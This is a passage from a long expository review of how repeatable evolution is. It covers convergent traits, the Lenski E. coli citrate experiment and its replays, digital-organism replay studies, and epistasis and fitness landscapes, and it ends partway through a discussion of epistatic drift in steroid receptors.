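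The contrast between the woodpecker's beak and the aye-aye's finger seems to be part of a pattern among grub-eaters. Madagascar, where the aye-aye lives, has no woodpeckers, and neither do New Guinea and Hawaii. On New Guinea the striped possum, a marsupial, also tears open wood and hooks out grubs with an elongated finger, though it uses the fourth finger and the aye-aye the third. On Hawaii the ʻakiapōlāʻau hammers with the lower half of its bill and probes with the upper half. On the Galápagos the woodpecker finch probes with a twig or cactus spine held in its beak. In these examples the mammals use a finger and the birds use a bill, or a tool held in one, which agrees with the argument in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* that convergence becomes less likely the more distantly two species are related.

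### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Some innovations that seem to have evolved only once may have evolved more often, because evidence of the other cases could have been lost. In 2006 the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 78 evolutionary innovations and found that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. Live Science lists eyes, ears, venom injection and multicellularity among the repeated innovations, and the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language among the apparently unique ones. Most of the apparently unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones appeared much later.

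Vermeij thought that this difference in age was largely an illusion. If several lineages evolved the same innovation long ago and all but one died out without leaving fossils, the innovation will look unique. Two lineages may also have evolved it separately, but so long ago that biologists now think they inherited it from a common ancestor. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* summarises his conclusion that convergence has probably been common throughout the history of life.

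The effect could be large. Suppose that an innovation evolved five times, and that each origin has a 20% chance of leaving evidence we can recognise today. There is a 67% chance that we know about the innovation, and a 41% chance that we know of exactly one origin. So 61% of the known innovations of this kind would look unique, even though each evolved five times. If each origin had a 90% chance of leaving evidence, almost none would look unique.

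The example shows that when an event is very old, its apparent uniqueness is weak evidence that it was improbable. It does not show that other origins existed and were lost, because a truly unique event would leave the same record. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had already warned in 1986 that a trait may seem unique because every other lineage that had it is extinct, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

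An innovation can also be easy to evolve and still arise only once or twice, because the first lineages to have it outcompete any that start later. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes this argument about phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which organisms do with two unrelated systems, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal. Both arose early, and any later system would have started out crude and had to compete with microbes that already used light efficiently. If this is right, the number of origins on Earth is a poor guide to how easily phototrophy evolves on other planets. It might evolve readily on a planet without competitors, even though a third system would have almost no chance here.

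Vermeij and Tracy Thomson published a more detailed count for molluscs in February 2026. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that they identified 96 unique traits, such as the muscular foot and the radula, a band of tiny teeth. Molluscs evolved 46 of these traits in their first 96 million years and 50 in the 444 million years since. The rate fell from about one every 2 million years to one every 9 million, although the number of species grew. Vermeij concludes that molluscs have become more predictable, because later changes more often repeat earlier ones.

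Part of the decline may come from how biologists divide animals into traits, since the features that define a whole group are bound to be old. But the rate rose again after mass extinctions. We should expect such a rise if established species had been keeping newcomers out, while lost evidence would not obviously produce one.

In UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij argues that photosynthesis, seeds and mineralised bones would reappear in a replay of evolution, but at different times and in somewhat different forms. One of his examples is the barnacle, a relative of crabs that lives much like a mussel. Both have shells and feed by filtering water, but their bodies are clearly different.

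### Gouldian repetition and true convergence

Gould himself described evolution repeating itself. In several groups of crustaceans, the front walking legs evolved into mouthparts called maxillipeds, which he attributed to developmental pathways they had all inherited. Selection favoured the change each time, but the change was possible only because of how crustaceans develop. Powell and Mariscal call such cases Gouldian repetition, in which selection acts repeatedly on an inherited way of developing that could easily have been different. They call all other cases true convergence. If we rewound the tape to before crustaceans existed, we would have no reason to expect maxillipeds, however many times they have evolved since.

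The number of cases in a catalogue of convergence matters less than what the cases are. Powell and Mariscal propose judging each case by three measures. Specificity is how many features the similar traits share. Blubber is more specific than insulation, so it is less likely to recur but more informative if it does. Independence is how little the traits owe to the same inherited developmental mechanisms. The best way to assess it is to disable genes and see what each one does. Distance on the family tree is a rougher guide, because distant relatives sometimes reuse the same ancient genes. Scope is how common the conditions necessary for the trait are, and the rarest condition sets the limit.

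For some well-known cases, the measures come out roughly like this:

| | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean anole types | High | Low (one genus) | Narrow (requires anoles) |
| Ant mimicry | Fairly high | Moderate (all arthropods) | Narrow (requires ants) |
| Streamlined body | Low | High (vertebrates and squid) | Wide (requires a fluid and a firm body) |
| Dolphin-like body | Fairly high | Fairly low (vertebrates only) | Narrower (requires a vertebrate body plan) |
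| Image-forming eye | High | Fairly high (several phyla) | Wide (requires light) |

Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, so it is a safe prediction wherever there are ants. But these cases don't show that ants themselves were likely to evolve. If ants would rarely evolve in other histories, their mimics would be rare too.

The streamlined body has the opposite weakness. Gould would have accepted it as one of the broad channels that physics imposes. McGhee went further and predicted that swimmers on Europa would look "very similar" to a porpoise or a shark. His prediction is well supported but not very informative if he meant only the spindle shape. If he meant other features too, the squid is a problem, because it has the spindle shape and camera-type eyes but otherwise looks nothing like a shark. The fuller resemblance occurs only among vertebrates, which all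 inherited a backbone.

Losos and Beatty both read the anoles as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reject the lizards as a test of radical contingency because all the lineages began with nearly the same way of developing. The disagreement is partly about which of Gould's two thought experiments the lizards are supposed to test. One replays evolution from an identical start, and the anoles are good evidence that the results are often similar, because the lineages started out nearly alike. The other replays evolution with an altered past, and lineages with a shared starting point can't test what difference that would make. The anoles therefore support a forecast about the next anole lineage to reach a large Caribbean island, but not one about what would live in the trees there if lizards had never evolved.

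Image-forming eyes do best on all three measures. Vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods and some jellyfish and their relatives have camera-type eyes with a lens and a retina. These eyes may not have evolved independently, because the same gene, *Pax-6*, starts eye development in animals as different as flies and mice, and the light-sensitive cells may have a single origin. Powell and Mariscal answer that *Pax-6* does not determine the lens, the retina or the other features that make the eyes similar. They think complex eyes are a robust outcome once light-sensitive cells exist, but they leave open whether such cells would evolve in most histories.

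The distinction is hard to apply because classifying a case as Gouldian repetition requires knowing that the inherited way of developing could easily have been different, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks backbones were likely to evolve anyway will see the dolphin shape as stronger evidence than someone who thinks they were a fluke. Powell and Mariscal acknowledge that nobody can be certain without examples of life from elsewhere. Their measures still help because they require both sides to state which conditions a prediction assumes.

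Sabre teeth and C4 photosynthesis are both weaker evidence against Gould when treated this way. Every sabre-toothed lineage inherited canine teeth from the early relatives of mammals. C4 photosynthesis has evolved only in flowering plants, and it solves a problem that exists because plants inherited rubisco. If evolution were replayed from early flowering plants on a planet that became hot and dry enough, C4 plants would very probably evolve again, but if the replay began before rubisco existed, the problem that C4 photosynthesis solves might never arise.

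Even true convergence may have causes other than selection. The hammerhead ribozyme, a piece of RNA that cuts itself, has arisen many times, quite possibly because an unusually large number of sequences fold into that shape. Scossa and colleagues criticize studies of plant chemistry for attributing similar compounds almost exclusively to selection, although inherited constraints and genetic drift can also produce them, and separating the three causes is very difficult. Caffeine production is scattered across flowering plants, and the enzymes each lineage used depended largely on which members of one gene family it had kept.

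Scossa and colleagues also suggest that compounds are most likely to evolve repeatedly if they have several uses, simple structures and short production pathways that begin close to the basic chemistry all plants share. Cyanogenic glycosides, which release cyanide when an animal chews the plant, are one or two enzymatic steps away from ordinary amino acids, and distant lineages have evolved them. By contrast, the cancer drugs paclitaxel and vinblastine come from long, complicated pathways that only a few kinds of plant have. Complexity does not always prevent repeated evolution, however. C4 photosynthesis requires changes to both the chemistry and the anatomy of the leaf, but the ancestors of C4 plants already used the main enzymes for other purposes, so these enzymes did not have to evolve anew.

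## Replaying evolution in the laboratory, 1988 to 2026

Catalogues of convergence leave out the lineages that faced a problem and failed to solve it. In the laboratory, a biologist can start a known number of populations from one ancestor, give them all the same problem and count the failures too. Richard Lenski began a small version of Gould's replay with bacteria at the University of California, Irvine, in 1988, a year before Gould wrote that nobody could possibly carry it out.

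### Three designs

Blount and colleagues describe three experimental designs, two of which correspond to Gould's two thought experiments. In a parallel replay, researchers start identical populations in identical conditions, so any differences at the end are due to chance. In a historical difference experiment, they let populations evolve separately and then move them all to the same new environment.

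An analytic replay combines the two ideas. Researchers freeze samples of a population as it evolves, then revive samples of different ages and let each evolve again many times. If an outcome recurs more often from the later samples, something that happened in between made it more likely.

### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh broth, as Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. The bacteria multiply to about 500 million cells per flask, run out of glucose, and stop growing until the next transfer. Growing back a hundredfold each day takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6, doublings, which adds up to about 2,400 generations a year. Every 75 days the laboratory freezes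 a sample of each population, and researchers can revive the cells later.

The bacteria reproduce without sex and receive no genes from outside, so all the differences between populations began as new mutations. To measure fitness, researchers grow two types in the same flask and count how many times each doubles. A type with a fitness of 1.1 doubles 11 times while its rival doubles 10 times.

The 12 populations have changed in many of the same ways. Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount reports in *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017) that all have become much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly, without ever stopping. Their cells are larger and grow faster on glucose. The populations also have mutations in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. They start growing almost at once after each transfer, whereas the ancestor took about an hour.

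The populations also differ. Half evolved a much higher mutation rate. All the populations have similar, though not equal, fitness on glucose, but their fitness on other foods varies considerably. Several have split into lineages that live together in one flask. Lenski had used little glucose to try to prevent this, because a sparse population leaves fewer waste products for a second type to live on.

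Lenski planned to run the experiment for 2,000 generations. In 2022 it moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, where it reached 82,000 generations. By November 2025 Barrick had brought it back to Michigan State University, where it had run for most of its history, as Mauger (2025) reports in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*.

A biologist who had studied 11 of the flasks could have predicted that the cells in the twelfth would become larger and fitter on glucose. Predicting how well they would grow on another sugar would have been much harder.

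### Moving the bacteria to maltose

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues used these populations to measure the separate effects of adaptation, chance and history. They took one clone from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone, 36 in all. These evolved for 1,000 generations in the same broth with a different sugar, maltose. The final value of a trait in population $j$ founded by clone $i$ can be written as

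$$y_{ij} = \mu + H_i + C_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the populations, $H_i$ is the amount by which the descendants of clone $i$, as a group, differ from that average, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount by which one population differs from the others with the same founder. The effect of adaptation is the change in $\mu$ over the 1,000 generations, the effect of history is the variation in $H_i$, and the effect of chance is the variation in $C_{ij}$. At the start there is no variation from chance, because the three populations founded by each clone are identical.

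For example, suppose two clones begin with a fitness of 0.7 and 1.1 on maltose, and each founds two populations. If each pair ends with one population at 1.2 and the other at 1.3, adaptation has raised the average from 0.9 to 1.25 and removed the effect of history, and the remaining differences are due to chance. If one pair ends at 1.0 and 1.1 and the other at 1.4 and 1.5, the overall average has risen just as much, but the averages of the two pairs still differ by the original 0.4.

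In the real experiment, the clones at first differed greatly in their fitness on maltose, but their descendants quickly became much more alike. Cell size, which had less influence on fitness, kept more of the differences between the founders. Selection can therefore remove the effects of history from a trait that matters to fitness and leave them in another trait of the same organism.

All 12 clones had the same ancestor and had lived in the same conditions, so the differences that counted as history in this experiment had arisen by chance in the earlier one. These differences had mattered little on glucose, but when the food changed to maltose, some clones were much better suited to it than others, although nothing in their earlier environment had favoured growth on maltose.

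Blount and colleagues report that fitness also converged in several later experiments, though genetic differences often remained. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes such a result for a virus.

### The flask that turned cloudy

Lenski's broth always contained a second possible food, citrate, the acid that makes oranges taste sharp. Citrate helps the bacteria obtain iron, and the broth contains about 12 times as much of it as glucose. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it makes the necessary transporter protein only when oxygen is absent. Lenski recalls wondering at the start whether the bacteria would evolve the ability to use citrate with oxygen present. He thought it might be easy, in which case all the populations would soon do it, or impossible.

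In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Its bacteria were eating the citrate and had become far more numerous. Frozen samples later showed that the first weak citrate users had appeared by about generation 31,500. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by generation 75,000.

One success in 12 populations is a poor guide to how likely the outcome was, because it is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.2% to 38% (a 95% confidence interval). It also doesn't show whether the population succeeded through a single lucky event or because its earlier history had made success more likely.

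A lack of ordinary single-letter DNA mutations could not have been the obstacle. By generation 31,000, each population had produced more than 2 trillion new cells. At a typical rate of one error per 10 billion letters copied, every letter in the genome had mutated about 200 times in each population. The daily transfers discarded most of these mutants, but a highly beneficial mutation should still have spread in many populations. Either the decisive mutation was of a much rarer type or it was useful only after other mutations.

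To find out, Blount revived clones from different times in the population's past and let them evolve again. If the population had just been lucky, clones of every age should have had the same small chance of evolving citrate use, but if earlier mutations had made it more likely, later clones should have succeeded more often. He spent nearly three years on these replays and tested more than 40 trillion cells. American Scientist reports that citrate use evolved again 17 times, always in clones from generation 20,000 or later.

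All 17 successes came from the later clones, which is good evidence that history mattered. If a quarter of the cells tested had come from earlier clones, and every cell had the same chance of success, the probability of this result would be $0.75^{17}$, or less than 1%. But the outcome was still far from certain after generation 20,000, since only about one in every 2.4 trillion cells tested succeeded.

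### The preparatory mutations

Blount and his colleagues divide the history of the trait into three phases. Potentiating mutations make the trait possible or more likely, an actualizing mutation produces it in a weak form, and refining mutations improve it.

In American Scientist's account, potentiation began with acetate, the acid in vinegar, which the bacteria that ate glucose fastest leaked as waste. Just before generation 20,000, a mutant arose that switched to eating the acetate early. Two later mutations in its descendants improved growth on acetate by changing a chain of reactions that also processes citrate. These cells were therefore better prepared to live on citrate even before they could absorb it.

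The actualizing mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a copy of the transporter gene, *citT*, next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The new citrate users were still inefficient because the transporter has to export another useful compound, usually succinate, for each citrate it brings in. A refining mutation activated a second transporter that recovers the succinate. The improved citrate users then multiplied until the difference was visible in the flask.

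Some of the other populations had one or both of the first two acetate mutations, but none had all three. When researchers removed the third mutation from an early citrate user, citrate use became harmful to the cell.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested the role of history more directly. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and a series of later clones, then measured how each modified clone did against an otherwise identical one without the active gene. Along the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use, the effects were:

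| Age of the clones | Effect on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| 29,000 generations and later | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The ability to take in citrate was probably slightly useful at the beginning, though the evidence for this is weak. Adaptation to glucose then made it harmful, even though it was the first step towards a much richer food supply. It became useful again only later.

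A small benefit was not enough for citrate users to spread in the early generations because other mutations were more beneficial. Suppose that a new citrate user has a fitness of 1.017 and another mutant, better at using glucose, has a fitness of 1.10. While the ancestor doubles 100 times, the citrate user doubles 101.7 times and the glucose mutant 110 times. The ratio of glucose mutants to citrate users therefore grows by a factor of $2^{8.3}$, or about 315, in 15 days. Since the bacteria don't have sex, a cell can have both mutations only if its own lineage acquires both. By generation 29,000, large improvements in using glucose had become scarce, and an advantage of 2.4% was among the largest available.

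These results do not fully explain the replays. The clone from generation 20,000 on the main lineage was still in the harmful phase, although replays had begun to succeed with clones of that age. Replays may have succeeded that early partly because some used plates with citrate as the only food, so weak citrate users did not have to compete with cells living on glucose.

All 12 populations have mutations in *nadR*, a gene that Leon and colleagues suspect of causing the harmful phase. Competition from glucose mutations has since weakened in all of them. Leon and colleagues therefore think citrate use could still evolve in other flasks if suitable mutations rebalance the cells' metabolism, but they do not predict when.

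Living on citrate has remained difficult for the bacteria. In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues kept citrate users in a citrate-only broth for 2,500 generations. Growth improved, but many cells died, and some evolved clones were less fit than their ancestors even in the broth where they had evolved. Knowing that a lineage will enter a new niche is therefore a poor basis for predicting that it will soon adapt well to it.

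### The dispute over direct selection

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) argued that bacteria could easily evolve to use citrate, and that Lenski's daily transfers had made this look rare. They kept bacteria for weeks in flasks where citrate was the only food, or where a small amount of glucose or glycerol soon ran out. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. In a broth much like Lenski's, but with a week between transfers, even his founding strain evolved citrate use within nine weeks. Strains without *citT* never did, and the mutants they sequenced had the same kinds of genetic change as Lenski's. They concluded that no new genetic information had evolved.

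Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, proposed that duplications of the transporter gene may help a cell a little while the glucose is gone, but are unstable. At the paper's suggested loss rate of 1% per cell per generation, about 6% of carriers would lose the duplication each day, and half would lose it in ten days. The duplications may also slow growth on glucose. Lenski's experiment supplies fresh glucose every day, so a slightly improved cell may disappear before it can acquire the next mutation.

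Lenski and Blount replied on Lenski's blog, and Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes their reply. Their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks when they put prepared clones on citrate plates. They argued that faster evolution under other conditions did not make the trait any less rare under theirs. They also rejected the claim about information, saying that rearranged genes that let a cell live on a new food are new information, just as *On the Origin of Species* was a new book even though all its words had appeared in other books.

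The Idaho results show that the long preparation is unnecessary when citrate is the only food for weeks. A cell that can use citrate even badly will then outgrow cells that cannot grow at all, as Leon and colleagues also point out. But the transfer schedule alone cannot explain Blount's replays, because he compared early and late clones under the same conditions and only the late ones evolved citrate use.

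The same trait can be almost certain to evolve in one environment and depend on a rare history in another, so a forecast has to specify how long the bacteria will go without glucose. Van Hofwegen and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote that Lenski's experiment refutes Gould's idea of contingency because the other populations evolved so similarly.

### Replays of other outcomes

Citrate use is one unusual trait, studied because it was surprising, but researchers have since replayed other events. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage won out although its early members were less fit than those of a lineage that later died out, so a prediction based only on their fitness at that time would have been wrong. Blount and colleagues describe replays in which the eventual winners tended to win again because they were more likely to acquire mutations with large benefits.

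Lenski and his colleagues could not reproduce one extinction. After citrate users took over their flask, a minority that could not use citrate survived beside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. The team restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier times, and the minority survived in all 40. If the chance of extinction had been above about 7% in each replay, they would probably have seen it at least once. Lenski suspects an accident, such as impure water or soap left in a flask. Nobody recorded such an accident, and nobody could have predicted it from knowledge of the bacteria alone.

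In 2012, Justin Meyer and colleagues studied phage lambda, a virus that normally enters *E. coli* through the surface protein LamB. When the bacteria evolved to make less LamB, the virus evolved to enter through a different protein, OmpF, in about a quarter of 96 populations. This required four mutations, but the early ones helped the virus attach to LamB, so selection favoured them before the virus could use OmpF. That may be why this innovation was much more repeatable than citrate use.

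Whether the virus evolved the new route still depended on the bacteria, because certain other mutations in the host prevented it. A forecaster who knew everything about the virus would also have needed to predict how the bacteria would evolve.

### Evolving computer programs

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. A researcher can save every generation and replay evolution from it hundreds of times. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes one study in which such organisms evolved associative learning. A single mutation, 26 steps along the lineage before learning appeared, raised the probability that learning would evolve by 64 percentage points, even though the mutation was harmful when it arose.

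Ferguson and Lalejini ran a similar test on evolutionary search, a method that solves problems by mutating and selecting candidate programs. The programs had to classify a number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. The researchers evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs for 200 generations each. Only three populations produced a perfect solution, and 529 got stuck with a best program that solved exactly 75% of the training cases. The researchers then replayed the three successful populations 100 times from every generation up to the solution.

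In one of them, the share of replays that succeeded jumped from 1% to 40% between generations 38 and 39. With 100 replays, the margin of error at 40% is about 10 percentage points, so the jump was not due to sampling error. The best score did not reveal the jump, because the best program solved 75% of the cases both before and after. By generation 57 nearly every replay succeeded, although the original population did not find the solution until generation 75.

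In one of the other two populations, by contrast, the success rate rose from 5% to 62% in the same generation as the best score rose from 75% to 76%. In the other, the best score reached 99% but a perfect solution became no more likely, and the final breakthrough came almost without warning. Higher fitness is therefore an unreliable sign that a population is getting closer to an innovation.

These replays can explain a success but are little help in forecasting one, because researchers must already have seen the outcome to know which population to rewind. If no population has succeeded, the replays will probably all fail too, so researchers will not learn which populations came closest. Ferguson and Lalejini also say that nobody yet knows whether potentiating events found in one population are a guide to others.

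### A survey of 51 studies

In 2018, Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 5 used analytic replays and 14 used historical differences (some used more than one design). The reviewers found that populations in the same conditions usually change in the same general direction, but that striking exceptions occur even in small experiments. In one study, five populations of algae given extra carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways.

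Populations that are equally fit in the environment where they evolved often differ when researchers test them elsewhere. Most studies measure only a few traits in a few conditions, so it is easy to overestimate repeatability. A forecast tested only in the original environment might look accurate but fail when conditions change.

The historical difference experiments suggest that selection is less able to make populations alike the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments differed. The comparison of close and distant relatives in nature also supports this. Forecasts based on results from one population should therefore be more accurate for its close relatives than for distant ones.

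We cannot use the survey to estimate what percentage of evolution is repeatable, because Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and the experiments differed too much for a formal statistical analysis.

### From flasks to deep time

At 20 years per generation, 82,000 generations would take about 1.6 million years, which is less than a third of one percent of the time since the Burgess animals lived. Small differences in the flasks may disappear, or they may build on one another, as they did before citrate use evolved. The experiments are too short to show which is more common over hundreds of millions of years.

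The conditions are also much simpler than in nature, which could make evolution look either more or less repeatable than it is. A constant environment with one main food probably makes populations evolve more alike than they would in a changing environment with many foods, predators and competitors. But Lenski's bacteria cannot acquire genes from other species. The few wild strains of *E. coli* that use citrate in the presence of oxygen evidently got the ability that way, on small rings of DNA called plasmids. An innovation that is rare in an isolated flask could therefore be much easier to acquire in a gut full of other bacteria.

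The experiments also had similar starting points. Even Travisano's clones had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations and differed by a handful of mutations each. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about histories in which a major group, such as the vertebrates, never arose. Bacteria also have no embryos, so these replays cannot test how much an inherited way of building a body restricts what can evolve next.

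Finally, an experiment with few replays will usually miss rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs in one history out of a thousand, an experiment with 12 populations has only about a 1% chance of producing it.

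## Interacting mutations and the decay of predictability, 2006 to 2026

When an outcome needs several mutations in the right order, researchers may have to watch many populations before one reaches it. It is quicker to build the combinations of mutations in the laboratory, measure each one and work out which routes selection could have taken. These measurements explain why some mutations, like the one that let Lenski's bacteria take in citrate, are useful only after certain others. They also indicate how long knowledge of a mutation's effect stays valid.

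### An order that selection cannot follow

John Maynard Smith compared the evolution of a protein to a game in which a player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate must be a word. Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013), in *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*, repeat his example, which goes from WORD through WORE, GORE and GONE to GENE. The player can't start by changing the W to a G, because GORD is not a word, but can make that change once the D has become an E.

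The game illustrates epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on the other mutations present. In sign epistasis, this dependence is so strong that a mutation helps in some genotypes and is useless or harmful in others.

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, found it in a gene that protects bacteria from antibiotics related to penicillin. The gene encodes an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Two of its mutations have the names G238S and M182T. The table gives the concentration of the antibiotic cefotaxime needed to stop the bacteria from growing, in micrograms per millilitre, which stands in here for fitness:

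| | Without G238S | With G238S |
|---|---|---|
| Without M182T | 0.088 | 1.4 |
| With M182T | 0.063 | 32 |

G238S alone raises resistance 16-fold, and adding M182T raises it another 23-fold. M182T alone gives the bacteria no measurable benefit (the small drop in resistance is within the margin of error), so selection will spread it only if G238S is already present.

The physical reason is that G238S makes the enzyme better at attacking cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T stabilises the enzyme but slightly slows the reaction, so it helps only after something else has made the enzyme unstable. Maynard Smith's game fits influenza for the same reason. Gong and colleagues reconstructed the 39-mutation path by which one of the virus's proteins evolved, and also put each mutation alone into the original protein. Several were harmful there because they made the protein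 less stable, but they had spread through the virus population without harm because stabilising mutations had come before or with them.

Some pairs of mutations raise fitness together, but either one lowers it alone. *Evolutionary Hysteresis* (Piszkin and Vural, 2025) uses a simple model in which the original type has a fitness of 1, each single mutant has $1+s-J$, and the double mutant has $1+2s$. Here $s$ is the benefit of each mutation and $J$ is the penalty for combining parts that do not match. With $s = 0.05$ and $J = 0.1$, each single mutant has a fitness of 0.95 and the double mutant has 1.10, so selection alone will keep the population at the original type even though the double mutant is fitter. A fitness landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains such pairs.

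Epistasis may also make a population lag behind its environment, because the population stays on an old fitness peak after conditions have begun to favour another. Piszkin and Vural looked for this lag in two decades of DNA samples from a lake bacterium. For about 65% of the gene variants that rose and fell with the seasons, the frequency at a given water temperature depended on whether the lake was warming or cooling. This is clear evidence that the frequencies depended on past conditions, but weaker evidence of epistasis, because in their simulations a population without epistasis showed the same lag when the environment changed faster than it could adapt.

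### Eighteen routes out of 120

G238S and M182T belong to a set of five mutations that together raise resistance from 0.088 to 4,100 micrograms per millilitre. The five can occur in $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ orders. Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of them, measured the resistance of each, and counted an order as open only if every step increased resistance. Of the 120 orders, 102 were blocked and 18 were open.

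The 18 routes are not equally likely. If every helpful mutation is equally likely to be the next to spread, four routes account for half of all runs. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, which is more realistic, two routes do. In one of the most likely routes, resistance climbs from 0.088 to 1.4, 360, 2,100, 2,900 and 4,100. Because two routes account for half of all runs, two independent populations would follow the same route at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 120 if all 120 orders were open and equally likely. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that a replay of protein evolution "might be surprisingly repetitive".

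The same interactions make evolution more dependent on its history. A biologist who tested M182T only in the original gene would have dismissed it, even though every route to the fittest version of the gene includes it. Blocked routes make replays from the same starting point more alike, but each step is possible only because of the steps before it. Sign epistasis can therefore reduce contingency in the sense of unpredictability while increasing it in the sense of causal dependence on the past.

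The count of 18 has a narrow scope, though. Weinreich and colleagues chose five mutations that they already knew worked well together, and counted only the ways a population could collect those five. Real bacteria can acquire other mutations, pick up resistance genes from their neighbours or encounter a different drug before they have all five. The 32 combinations also formed a landscape with a single peak, so no population in the calculation could get stuck before reaching it.

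### A landscape with 514 peaks

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a much larger landscape. In the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim inhibits, they varied nine DNA letters, which encode three neighbouring amino acids, in every possible way, giving $4^9$, or 262,144, versions. They measured the fitness of 99.7% of these by growing them together with the drug and tracking which became more common.

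The landscape has 514 peaks, 408 of them less fit than the ordinary gene. Theorists since Wright had worried that populations on such a landscape would mostly stop at poor peaks. The researchers simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version of the gene and moving uphill one mutation at a time. Only 74 of the peaks are high, but 76.5% of the populations ended on one of them. Versions of the gene on these peaks resist the drug at least a hundred times as well as the ordinary gene.

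But when 1,000 populations started from the same version, they ended on about 30 different high peaks on average, and 36% of them reached the most common one. A forecast that a population would become highly resistant would have been right about three times in four, but a forecast of its exact sequence would usually have been wrong, even with knowledge of the whole landscape.

This result conflicts less with Weinreich's than it may seem to, because routes to any one destination were similarly scarce. About 21% of the shortest routes to a high peak from five mutations away were open, compared with 15% (18 of 120) in the other gene. But Weinreich and colleagues had fixed the destination in advance, whereas this landscape had 74 high peaks, and nearly half of all the versions in it could reach every one of them.

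The high peaks are easy to reach partly because all of them have one of two similar amino acids at the middle position. These two happen to be encoded by similar DNA sequences, so one mutation can often turn one into the other. High peaks may be harder to reach in other genes, and Papkou and colleagues point out that they varied only a tiny part of a single gene. Unlike a natural population, their simulated populations also started from random sequences, where the enzyme usually did not work at all.

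Still, their gene is not the only example. Some *E. coli* proteins switch genes on or off by binding to short stretches of DNA, and researchers have mapped how well different versions of these stretches work. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* reports 2,092 peaks among 17,765 versions of one binding site, but only 58 of those peaks work better than the natural version. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, the peaks lie about as far apart as versions picked at random. This scattering may help evolution find high peaks, because most starting points then have one within reach.

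Differences between equally good peaks can matter when the environment changes. Some of the high peaks in the trimethoprim landscape have mutations that also protect against a chemically modified form of the drug, and one has a mutation that does not. Two hospitals with the same level of trimethoprim resistance might therefore get different results if they switched to the modified drug. Travisano's bacteria were similarly fit in glucose but differed when he moved them to maltose.

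### How long a mutation's effect lasts

A landscape describes a gene only as it was when measured. As a lineage evolves, the gene picks up mutations that can change the effects of all later ones. The biologist Joseph Thornton and his group measured how fast this happens.

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, studied the DNA-binding part of steroid hormone receptors, the proteins that let cells respond to hormones such as cortisol and oestrogen. They inferred ancestral sequences by comparing the receptors of living animals, then made seven of the ancestors in the laboratory. They added two modern versions, one from humans and one from a marine worm, and the nine proteins together cover 700 million years. In each protein they made every possible change of a single amino acid, 19 alternatives at each of 76 positions,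 and put the mutants into yeast cells that glow more brightly the better the protein binds to its DNA target.

About 60% of the mutations had significantly different effects in different versions of the protein, and 22% were helpful in one version and harmful in another. Most of the others destroyed the protein's function in every version. Only 5% of all the mutations had a milder effect that stayed the same across versions. Each amino acid that changed during the protein's history altered the effects of about 60 other mutations on average.

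Sudden changes were rare. For 92% of the mutations whose effects changed, the best description was a random walk, in which many small shifts accumulate at a steady rate in no particular direction. Park and colleagues call this epistatic drift. They measured its speed by a half-life $h$, defined as the amount of sequence change after which a group of mutations' old effects account for only half the variation in their new ones. After a divergence of $d$, the share that the old effects still account for is

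$$r^2 = 2^{-d/h}$$

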